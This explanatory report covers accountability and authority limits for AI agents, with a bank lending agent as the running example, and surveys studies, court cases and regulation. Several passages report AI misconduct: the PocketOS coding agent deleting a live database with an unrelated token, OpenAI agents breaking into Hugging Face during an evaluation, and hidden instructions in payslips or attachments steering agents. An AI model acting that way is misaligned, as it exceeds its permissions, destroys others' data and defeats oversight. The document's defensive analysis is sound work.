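*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants held a person more responsible for a team's mistake when the person's teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. Each of the 1,801 participants read about a bank's lending team that had made a mistake. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system, and the story didn't show which of them had caused the error. Participants then rated the person's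 responsibility from 0 to 100.

| Mistake | Person judged | Score when paired with a person | Score when paired with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (302 participants) | Oneself | 41 | 48 |
| Falsified client finances (602, shared with the next row) | Another employee | 51 | 65 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 54 | 65 |
| Loans too large to repay (296) | Oneself | 48 | 59 |
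| Discriminatory lending (601, shared with the next row) | Another employee | 55 | 64 |
| Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 45 | 56 |

Pairing someone with AI raised that person's responsibility score by 7 to 14 points, and the increase was about the same for a filing error as for falsified finances. People held themselves less responsible than they held others, but they also took on more responsibility when their partner was an AI system.

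The probable reason is that participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which AI raised the average score. Nyilasy and colleagues also tested whether people took the blame because AI threatened their sense of worth, or because they thought it had less of a mind, but found support for neither explanation.

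*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that, in a story about hacking bank accounts for profit, participants blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out or the reverse.

The lending experiments used imagined scenarios, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. The rating scales offered only two candidates, so participants could not assign responsibility to the manager who set the workload or the company that sold the software. The results therefore do not show whether the human partner would still receive extra blame if those parties were included. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if people knew that the AI had broad delegated authority. That would matter for a bank whose agent refuses applicants by itself, but the experiments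 did not describe such an agent to participants.

Even so, a bank should not assume that an officer who accepts blame had control. An officer may sincerely say "I should have caught it" after spending five minutes on a file that needed thirty. If the bank takes this at face value, it will retrain the officer and leave the agent unchanged.

### How courts and regulators assign responsibility

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is a simpler case. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the discount afterwards and did not get it.

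As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

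Air Canada is the accountable party under all four tests. It knew its own policy, could have corrected or removed the chatbot, could pay the difference and had to appear before the tribunal. The decision does not bind other courts, and it does not address what the chatbot's supplier might owe the airline. The error was also easy to prove because the correct policy was on the same website, and a refused borrower rarely has such accessible evidence.

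The EU's AI Act divides duties between companies before anything goes wrong. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Their duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit, do not apply yet. Once they do, the software company will have to manage risks, test and document the software, and supply instructions. The bank will have to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them.

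The bank can become the provider if it puts its own brand on the software or substantially modifies it. A bank that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer. A customer who uses a personal agent to apply for a loan is neither, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer.

This division makes it harder for the two companies to blame each other. But it assigns duties to companies, so it does not identify the person inside the bank who can pause the agent. The Act itself also does not entitle a wrongly refused applicant to compensation from either company.

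Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of the parts of the business he or she is responsible for. The FCA has decided against special rules for AI and applies this regime instead. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) summarises the regulator's position that neither AI nor outsourcing reduces senior managers' accountability. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that Rusu, an FCA official, announced the regulator would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing.

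The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that respondents to a consultation on AI considered existing governance rules sufficient. By July 2026, the Mills Review still judged the framework a strong foundation but expected growing pressure on the senior managers regime as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026).

*The Future of Agentic AI* (DRCF, March 2026), from a forum of the UK's financial, data protection, communications and competition regulators, says that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law. It warns that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents interact, because errors can spread between them and outsiders can see little of the process. It suggests mapping such systems, and perhaps using other agents to make them more transparent. It also points out that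 one retail assistant could concern all four regulators at once, so responsibility for supervising it may be hard to assign too. The paper is meant to start a discussion and is not policy.

The FCA followed on 19 October with practical guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good and poor practice. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), firms had struggled to apply general rules to new uses of AI, and a parliamentary committee had asked for guidance by the end of the year. Governance and accountability is one of the guidance's three topics. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, highlights the risk that firms rely too heavily on their suppliers. The financial lawyer Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, thought the guidance did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

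The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) deals with agents specifically. Albu reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether the firm builds or buys it. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls work in real time and under stress. A supplier cannot avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider, since an agent that arranges credit or gives financial advice may need authorisation. Our invented software company would therefore have to review what its product does, both now and whenever it adds a function.

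### Does naming a manager create a scapegoat?

A critic could accept all this and still object to making one manager answer for the agent. The head of consumer lending did not train the model, cannot inspect it and will not read 4,000 refusals a month. Naming her gives the public someone to blame and lets everyone else relax. On this view, the bank has only moved the blame from junior staff to a senior manager who doesn't control the agent either.

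The UK regime partly addresses this, because a senior manager is not automatically liable when something goes wrong. To discipline her under the duty of responsibility, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for the activity, and that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. If she tested the agent, watched its error rate and paused it when the rate rose, she has a defence even though 200 people received wrong refusals. This gives managers a reason to test and monitor agents, but it may also encourage paperwork that only makes them look careful.

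The failure of TSB's computer systems supports both sides. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new platform run by a sister company, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the supplier properly. This oversight was part of his job, so he was not just a convenient person to blame. But the regime had been in force for two years before the move, and having a responsible manager did not prevent the failure.

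A firm may also need to name more than one accountable person. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the UK regime prescribes no senior manager responsibility for AI, so firms have to decide who is accountable. It also expects widespread use of AI to involve the duties of many senior managers. One may be responsible for credit applications, another for complaints and a third for the technology. Naming a single "head of AI" would make that person responsible for lending decisions she has no power to change. It would be better to name one manager for each kind of decision, and to record which colleagues must supply her with information or carry out her instructions.

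Naming the head of lending may even protect the officers. The blame experiments suggest that people readily blame the person working with the machine, who at the bank is the officer. A written record that someone else chose the agent, set the workload and accepted the error rate gives investigators a reason to look beyond the officer. No one has tested whether such a record would change whom people blame.

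The bank can run a drill to test whether its manager has control of the agent. It picks one wrong refusal and asks her to explain it, reverse it and pause the agent for similar cases, using only the powers and staff she has on an ordinary day. If the pause takes three working days because she needs the software company's consent, about 30 more people will be wrongly refused in that time. The bank can then give her the missing powers or name someone who already has them. If nobody at the bank can pause the agent without asking a supplier, the bank should not yet let it refuse anyone.

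## Limits on what an agent may decide and do

A manager can pause the lending agent to stop all of its work, but the bank usually wants it to do some things and not others. The bank therefore needs an authority boundary, a stated limit on what an agent may decide or do, for whom, up to what value and until when. "The agent handles small loans" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether the agent may refuse a loan, or how many small loans one person may have.

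### The parts of a boundary

The bank could write the lending agent's boundary in seven parts:

| Part | What it settles | The lending agent's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Matter | Which kind of decision | Unsecured personal loans, but no mortgages, overdrafts or business loans |
| Permitted operation | What the agent may do about it | Approve applications, issue terms from the bank's price list and ask for missing documents; propose refusals but not send them |
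| Value limit | How much may be at stake | €5,000 per applicant in any 12 months, and €500,000 a day in total |
| Persons covered | Whose applications it may settle | Adult employees applying for themselves |
| Duration | When the permission ends | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the model changes |
| Right to delegate further | Whether it may pass work on | One named agent may read documents for it, and that agent may not pass the work on |
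| Approval required | Who else has to agree | An officer for every refusal, and the head of consumer lending for any exception to the criteria |

Self-employed applicants go to an officer because the agent is wrong in 23% of the cases where it would refuse them.

The value limit has two amounts, one per loan and one per day, because a cap on each loan does not cap the total. Suppose the agent normally approves 100 small loans a day, averaging €3,000 each, for a total of €300,000. With only the cap on each loan, a fault that made the agent approve all 500 of the day's applications at €5,000 each would cause the bank to lend €2.5 million that day. The daily cap limits the total to €500,000.

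People often don't specify which operations an agent may perform. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, relays a Forbes report about the investor Jason Yeh, who asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee. Finding a table and booking one concern the same matter and the same person, so only a limit on the operation could have allowed the search but prevented the booking. Vogel argues that permission to read an inbox should not become permission to send emails.

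A single request can also involve several operations. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a human resources agent about parental leave. The agent might explain the policy, calculate whether the employee is eligible, suggest a plan and file the request. James Cook of IBM told Aquino that a company has to be clear about which department owns any mistake. That is easier if each operation has its own limit and owner. For example, the agent could explain the policy to anyone but file a request only after the employee has confirmed the dates.

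### Four sets of permissions

Companies already have systems that control who may read which data, and it is tempting to rely on these for agents too. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that they cover only one of the four sets of permissions that make up an agent's authority:

$$\text{Authority} = \text{DataAccess} + \text{InferenceRights} + \text{ToolRights} + \text{ActionRights}$$

The plus signs mean that the sets are combined, not summed as numbers. For the lending agent, data access covers the application, payslips and bank statements. Inference rights cover what it may work out from them, such as the chance of default. Tool rights determine which programs it may call, and action rights determine what it may bring about by calling them.

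An agent with permission to read bank statements may find payments to a fertility clinic and infer that income will soon fall, without breaking any access rule. According to the book, an inferred attribute can be personal data even though the person never supplied it, and no consent covers it. Permission to use a tool also doesn't specify which decisions the agent may make, because the same loan system may be used to correct an address, approve a loan or refuse one.

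Darapaneni and colleagues call governing the last three sets at the moment of action "action control." This works well for tools and actions, since both pass through software that can block them. It works less well for inferences, because an inference happens inside the model and produces no request to block. The bank can give the agent monthly income totals instead of individual payments, and it can test whether forbidden attributes change the outcome, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with religion. Neither step guarantees that the agent won't make inferences it shouldn't.

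The four sets describe what an organisation means to permit, but an agent's credentials may reach much further than that.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a car-rental software firm, in a staging environment (a copy of the system used for testing). According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the firm's founder, Crane, the agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's hosting company, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

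The volume it deleted held the live database. Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

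Crane wrote this account before 27 April, when Railway recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

The two companies disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that more limited tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account.

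Those narrower tokens are limited mainly in where they work. PocketOS needed this token only for its web domains, but if those belonged to the live service, even a token restricted to that environment might have let the agent delete the live database. The token therefore lacked a limit on which operations it allowed. If it could only change domains, the agent could not have used it to delete a volume, wherever it found the token.

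Railway also had a safeguard that covered only one way of deleting a volume. It delayed the deletion by 48 hours when a person used its website, but carried out a program's command at once. Railway has since applied the delay to both. The bank would have the same gap if it checked each loan the agent issued but also accepted an overnight file of loans unchecked.

### Why an instruction is not a boundary

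PocketOS had told the agent to be careful. The agent's rules also prohibited destructive git commands, which alter the stored history of a program's code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Taken literally, that rule did not cover storage volumes. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. This list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model generated it afterwards from the conversation.

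Crane concludes that a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, is "advisory, not enforcing". A model receives these instructions as text, along with the task, files and everything else it reads. An instruction can make an output less likely, but not impossible. Suppose the bank's instruction "never send a refusal yourself" works 99.9% of the time. With 4,000 refusals a month, the agent will still send about four. If its credential doesn't allow it to send refusals, it will send none unless the credential system fails.

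Even the 99.9% holds only for the kind of files the bank tested. An applicant can write a document intended to make the agent ignore its instructions.

Instructions are still useful because they reduce the number of requests that a later check has to block, and because they can cover things no check could verify, such as a tactful tone with someone who has lost their job.

### Enforcing a limit step by step

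A real boundary needs an enforcement point, a place outside the model where software checks a proposed action and allows or refuses it. If the lending agent proposes a €4,000 loan, for example, the software checks the proposal before the loan can be issued.

1. The agent logs in under its own identity instead of an officer's. The bank can then tell its actions from hers, and shut it out without locking her out.
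2. A separate service gives it a credential for this application only. The credential lets it read one file and issue up to €5,000 to one applicant.
3. The agent submits its request to a program that compares it with the boundary. The program looks up the applicant's employment status and the day's lending total itself. If it relied on the agent's summary, a mistaken "employed" would get a self-employed applicant past the limit.
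4. The program records who asked for what, which rule applied and what happened, including when it refuses. The agent cannot edit this record.
5. The credential expires after 15 minutes, so a copy left in a file soon becomes useless. The boundary has its own end date, after which the program refuses everything until someone renews it.

The third step is easiest when the request has a fixed structure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) explains that a call to a well-defined software interface specifies an operation and its details, so the service can authenticate the caller, validate the request and record it. If the agent works the loan system by using a mouse on the officers' screens, the system may receive only a click. The bank should therefore give the agent a narrow "issue terms" command and no login to those screens.

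Credential expiry also leaves a gap, because an agent may keep notes from files it can no longer open. Zhu and Cai treat memory and lasting authority as separate, and Darapaneni and colleagues observe that most organisations have no rule for how long to keep what an agent remembers, since nobody decided to store it. The time limit in a boundary should cover the agent's notes as well as its credential.

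Records help only if somebody reads them. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public list of 59 incidents involving AI agents since July 2025. The median incident was discovered after 70 days, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. The list probably makes controls look worse than they are, because an action that a control blocks rarely becomes a public incident. But in 70 days, or about 50 working days, a lending agent that sent its own refusals at 200 a day would turn away 10,000 people.

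Limits must also hold when an agent tries to bypass them. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bank should keep the checking program, its settings and its records where the agent cannot use any of its credentials to change them.

### The confused deputy

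Checking only whether an agent has permission can still let the wrong action through. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes this problem in a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, it overwrote the bills. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

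A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. AI agents are especially prone to this because they act on text that strangers write. In the revenue department example, the citizen had no authority to order a refund, but the agent did, and it nearly ordered one because of a hidden line in an attachment. An applicant to the bank might likewise hide a request for a loan at 0% interest in a payslip.

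Hardy's solution was to attach the permission to the request. The user would have to give the compiler a token that identified a file and granted the right to write to it, and no user would have such a token for the billing file. The bank can do something similar by checking each action against both the agent's rights and those of the person whose request led to it. Applicants may supply documents and accept terms but not set interest rates, so the program rejects any rate that is not on the price list.

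This would not catch a hidden sentence that causes the agent to approve an unqualified applicant at the normal rate, because the agent is allowed to approve loans and the applicant is allowed to apply for one. To catch such a sentence, the bank has to screen the documents or have the checking program recheck the main lending criteria.

### Why authority should shrink at each handoff

Suppose the bank later lets its document-reading agent send foreign payslips to a translation agent. If each agent simply inherits the lending agent's credential, the translator can issue loans. It needs to read one document. The rule for avoiding this is

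$$A_{\text{next}} \subseteq A_{\text{current}} \cap T$$

where *A*<sub>current</sub> is the authority of the agent passing on the work and *T* is what the smaller task requires. No agent can pass on more than it has, and it should pass on less when the task needs less. A hidden instruction in a foreign payslip then reaches an agent that has no way to lend money.

Limits can also get lost on the way, especially when agents describe tasks to each other in ordinary language. "Approve up to €5,000, employees only" may turn into "approve up to €5,000". If each of five handoffs keeps the limit intact 98% of the time, and the failures are independent, all five keep it intact with probability

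$$0.98^5 \approx 0.904$$

or about 90%. Of 10,000 applications, some 960 would reach the last agent with the limit missing or altered.

Whether the failures are independent matters less here than whether the rate for each handoff is 98%. If the failures never fell on the same application, the result would be 90%, and if they always did, it would be 98%. The bank would have to measure the rate for each handoff, which may be lower for long or unusual tasks.

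An enforcement point at the end can compare every loan with the original limit and block any that break it, including when the limit's wording was lost along the way. Even if all 960 applications in a month produced loans that broke the limit, a check that missed one in 1,000 would let through about one.

Common technical standards do not provide this protection by themselves. The Model Context Protocol connects AI models to tools, and Agent2Agent lets agents exchange tasks. Zhu and Cai find that these protocols help systems work together but "do not establish trustworthy delegation". A correctly formatted message can still pass on authority its sender never had. Darapaneni and colleagues call for a record entry at each handoff, so the bank could at least see which agent dropped "employees only".

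### Amazon v. Perplexity

Everyone in the bank's chain works under the bank's rules. But when a customer sends an agent into another company's system, the customer might permit something that the company forbids.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. The assistant still accessed the store, without the identifying label that would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

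Precedent seemed to favour Amazon. Under a 2016 ruling against the company Power Ventures, a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

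The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled that order on 4 August 2026. The reasoning of Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, runs as follows:

1. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and access means entering the system.
2. The assistant is a tool and not a person, so the court has to ask who enters Amazon's system by using it.
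3. The assistant works in the user's browser. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly.
4. The user is therefore the one who enters, with the assistant's help.
5. Amazon is unlikely to prove that Perplexity accessed its computers at all.

The court also reasoned that judges should read a criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. It distinguished the Power Ventures case partly because the judges in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

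The court decided who was gaining access but did not decide whose authorisation counts, so the ruling does not establish that a customer's consent overrides a platform's objection. A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms for users. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that claims based on contract or tort remain open, and advises companies that run agents not to connect their own servers directly to other people's websites.

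Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and on 21 September it filed a revised complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law. In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, which could matter because the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them.

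IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's conditions on agents address the people who use them, not companies like Perplexity. Amazon's clearest legal claim may therefore be a contract claim against customers who had no idea the agent was unwelcome. Amazon at first suspended customers' accounts but later reversed that decision.

Customers can give an agent only the permissions they have. An Amazon account comes with conditions, and giving an agent the password does not remove them, so the agent needs permission from both the customer and Amazon. However, this gives platforms a veto, which they could use to keep out agents that find better prices elsewhere. Amazon sells its own AI agents, but it also objects to Muse on security grounds, saying that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that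 Muse cannot see passwords.

Banks now face the same conflict. Vogel reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not admit outside agents it had not vetted. David Sacks, a White House adviser, countered that customers had shared their data willingly. Both can be right, because a customer's consent to share data does not by itself oblige the bank to admit the agent. Until the two sides agree, the narrower permission should apply. A bank that turns away an applicant's agent should also tell the applicant and offer another way to apply, particularly since some people use an assistant because of a disability.

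### Decisions that should stay with people

Someone with the authority to make a decision may be barred from delegating it to an agent, however accurate the agent is. In November 2024, for instance, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. German administrative law allows an official decision to be fully automated only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Under that rule, software could be allowed to charge a fixed fee, however large, but not to use discretion to waive even a small one.

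One argument for calling such decisions non-delegable is that discretion requires a right over the rule itself. An official who waives a fee for someone recently widowed is deciding that the usual rule should not apply. The public gave the right to decide that to the official's office, and being skilled at applying the rule does not confer it. A more practical argument applies to rare and catastrophic decisions, which is that no track record exists for testing an agent's accuracy.

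But a ban can deprive people of better decisions. At the bank, the officers would refuse 80 more qualified applicants a month if they decided alone. A ban may also achieve little if a person signs whatever the agent proposes.

Requiring that a human mind make each decision can hurt the person the rule should protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so the taxpayer could not hold the office to it. One judge dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must keep up with automation.

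It is hard to argue on these grounds that an agent should not refuse loans under written criteria, since a loan officer would apply the same rules. The bank has better reasons to have people choose the criteria, decide on exceptions and set how many wrong refusals it will tolerate. Those decisions determine how much the applicants' interests count against the bank's, and an accuracy score doesn't measure whether that balance is fair.

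An agent's own limits are the clearest example of something it should not be able to change. If an agent can raise its €5,000 limit whenever a loan requires it, the limit does not restrict its lending.

### Can limits cover open-ended tasks?

A bank can easily set limits on loan approvals because it knows in advance what they involve. Suppose it instead asks an agent to help 1,000 customers who have fallen behind on their payments. The agent might reschedule a debt, find an unclaimed benefit, or think of something no employee would have, which is why the bank would use it. The bank couldn't list every permitted step, and if the list were short, the agent would constantly have to stop and ask. In Yan's experiment, people who mostly chose to be asked approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they saw.

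This is a good objection to listing steps, but the bank can limit the agent's effects instead. Whatever its plan, the agent can affect the world only through a few channels, such as payments, messages and changes to records. The bank could allow any plan that costs it no more than €200 per customer, sends no more than two messages a week and contacts nobody else without the customer's consent. The limits have to apply to totals, because reminders that are harmless individually become harassment if the agent sends 50 of them.

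The agent could also work on a draft. Abdelwahab describes how Railway collects proposed changes so that a customer can review them together before any take effect. In the same way, the agent could prepare a whole repayment plan on a copy of the customer's file, and an officer would judge one plan instead of 30 separate steps.

Some cases will still fall outside anything the bank wrote down. Contracts have the same problem, because the people writing them can't foresee everything. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) therefore stresses who holds the right to decide whatever a contract leaves out. The bank should keep that right, so the agent has to stop when its plan needs an effect that the boundary does not mention. If this happens with 50 of the 1,000 customers and each takes an officer half an hour, officers spend 25 hours on these cases. If it happens with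 400, they spend 200 hours, and the bank should ask whether the boundary is too narrow or the task is unsuitable for an agent.

Limits on effects cannot stop bad advice that stays within them. The agent might persuade a customer to pay the bank before paying the rent. That costs the bank nothing, takes one message and has the customer's consent, so the checking program would allow it. The bank would find out only by asking customers later whether they had fallen behind on their rent.

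## Reversibility: what can be undone, by whom and at what cost

Some of the lending agent's mistakes will fall within its limits, and no check will stop them. The harm they do depends partly on whether anyone can undo them.

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, compensable if they can only offset its effect, and irreversible if they can do neither. If a bank's AI agent enters the wrong repayment date in a borrower's file, the bank can restore the old date. If the agent collects a payment a week early, the bank can return the money and cover any overdraft fee, but the borrower may already have had a card declined at a checkout. If the agent deletes the only recording of a call in which the borrower agreed to new terms, the bank cannot recover the recording.

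*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses these three categories and adds a fourth, "idempotent", for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. The name is confusing because programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file.

Even with shared definitions, people classify the same action differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts it as irreversible because the software cannot restore the earlier state by itself. Zhai and colleagues' test depends on whether the result is acceptable under the user's new instructions, so it leaves out the recipient, whom a correction may not help.

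### From database sagas to agents

The idea of compensation comes from database research. Long transactions can tie up a database and delay shorter ones, so *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend whatever the saga has already done.

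For example, issuing a loan might take four steps: reserve the money, register the loan, set up the monthly payment and pay the borrower. If the payout fails, the system cancels the monthly payment, removes the loan from the register and releases the money. With *T* for a completed step and *C* for its compensation, the sequence is

$$T_1,\ T_2,\ T_3,\ C_3,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

The drawback of this arrangement is that others can see and use each step's result before the saga has finished. While the bank was holding the money for this loan, it may have reached its daily lending limit and turned away another borrower, and releasing the money does not bring that borrower back.

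Several recent systems apply sagas to AI agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), one of them, SagaLLM, plans compensating actions along with the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. POLAR itself works out a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so that a person can inspect it before approving. Knowing that an action has no recovery would help an officer decide whether to approve it, and an ordinary approval request leaves that out.

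A recovery sequence may also work only some of the time. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes weak reversibility, where recovery may be possible, from strong reversibility, where recovery works from every possible outcome of the action. A mistaken payout is weakly reversible if the bank can recall it only when the recipient hasn't spent the money. If the bank's system lists "recall" as the undo step without that condition, it will treat the payout as safer than it is.

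*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on long-running agents and found only 27 with any rollback mechanism. Those 27 cover three kinds of rollback: correcting the agent's stored memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and, most rarely, undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. One mistake may need more than one kind. If a bank's agent wrongly records that a borrower has defaulted, an officer can correct the file, but the agent may act on the error again next month unless its memory is also corrected.

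### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out what has to be true before anyone can say that an action is fully reversible:

1. The system has a full record of the earlier state.
2. Whoever acted can write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The wrong repayment date meets all three conditions if the bank saved the old date, the agent may edit the field and the borrower has not yet heard about the change. An audit log could preserve the old date without giving the agent a way to restore it. If the borrower has already moved savings to meet the new date, restoring the old one corrects the file without undoing the effect on the borrower's finances.

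Under the second condition, an action can be reversible for one party and not for another. PocketOS could not recover its deleted database, but its hosting company could. Anyone who claims that an action is reversible should therefore say who can reverse it, and how long that takes if the agent's owner has to ask someone else.

Safin and Balta point out that reversibility depends on what a tool does and how hard that is to roll back, not on who authorised it. A manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover. They therefore separate changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from those that are hard to undo, such as final submissions and payments. The bank can apply this distinction by having the agent prepare a pending refusal that an officer can still amend.

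### Classes R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi turn their conditions into five classes. The lending examples in the table are invented.

| Class | What recovery involves | Lending example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Read a credit file | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Edit an internal note after saving the old version | Act, then notify someone |
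| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable result at a limited cost | Collect a payment early, then refund it with any fees | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access or availability also belong here | Lock a customer out of an account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Send a customer's payslips to a stranger | Never act alone |

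An action's most serious effect determines its class. The class can also depend on the details of a request, since the same database tool may read a record or delete it. Any action the system doesn't recognise goes into R4. An organisation can move an action to a lower class by saving a copy first, but if the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. A disclosure always stays in R4, because a backup cannot take information back from someone who has read it.

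With help from AI, the researchers drafted classifications for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. They put the 333 tools that change nothing in R0. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) were in R4 and only 31 were in R1, the only class of changes that an agent may make without approval or a budget.

Irreversible tools are much more common than irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though Claude assigned the labels and Anthropic could not see what happened after each action. Agents probably spend most of their time reading and editing, and nearly half of these calls were for software engineering. The gap between tools and actions weakens a prediction by Zhai and colleagues, who estimate how many costly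 actions a task will involve from the share of its available tools that are hard to undo. Their method works only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often.

A rate of 0.8% can still add up over a long task. If irreversible calls occurred independently, a task with 100 calls would include at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 55\%$$

The real figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work.

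### How well the classes work

Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft classes and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the draft. Another 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower. The test was weak because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them.

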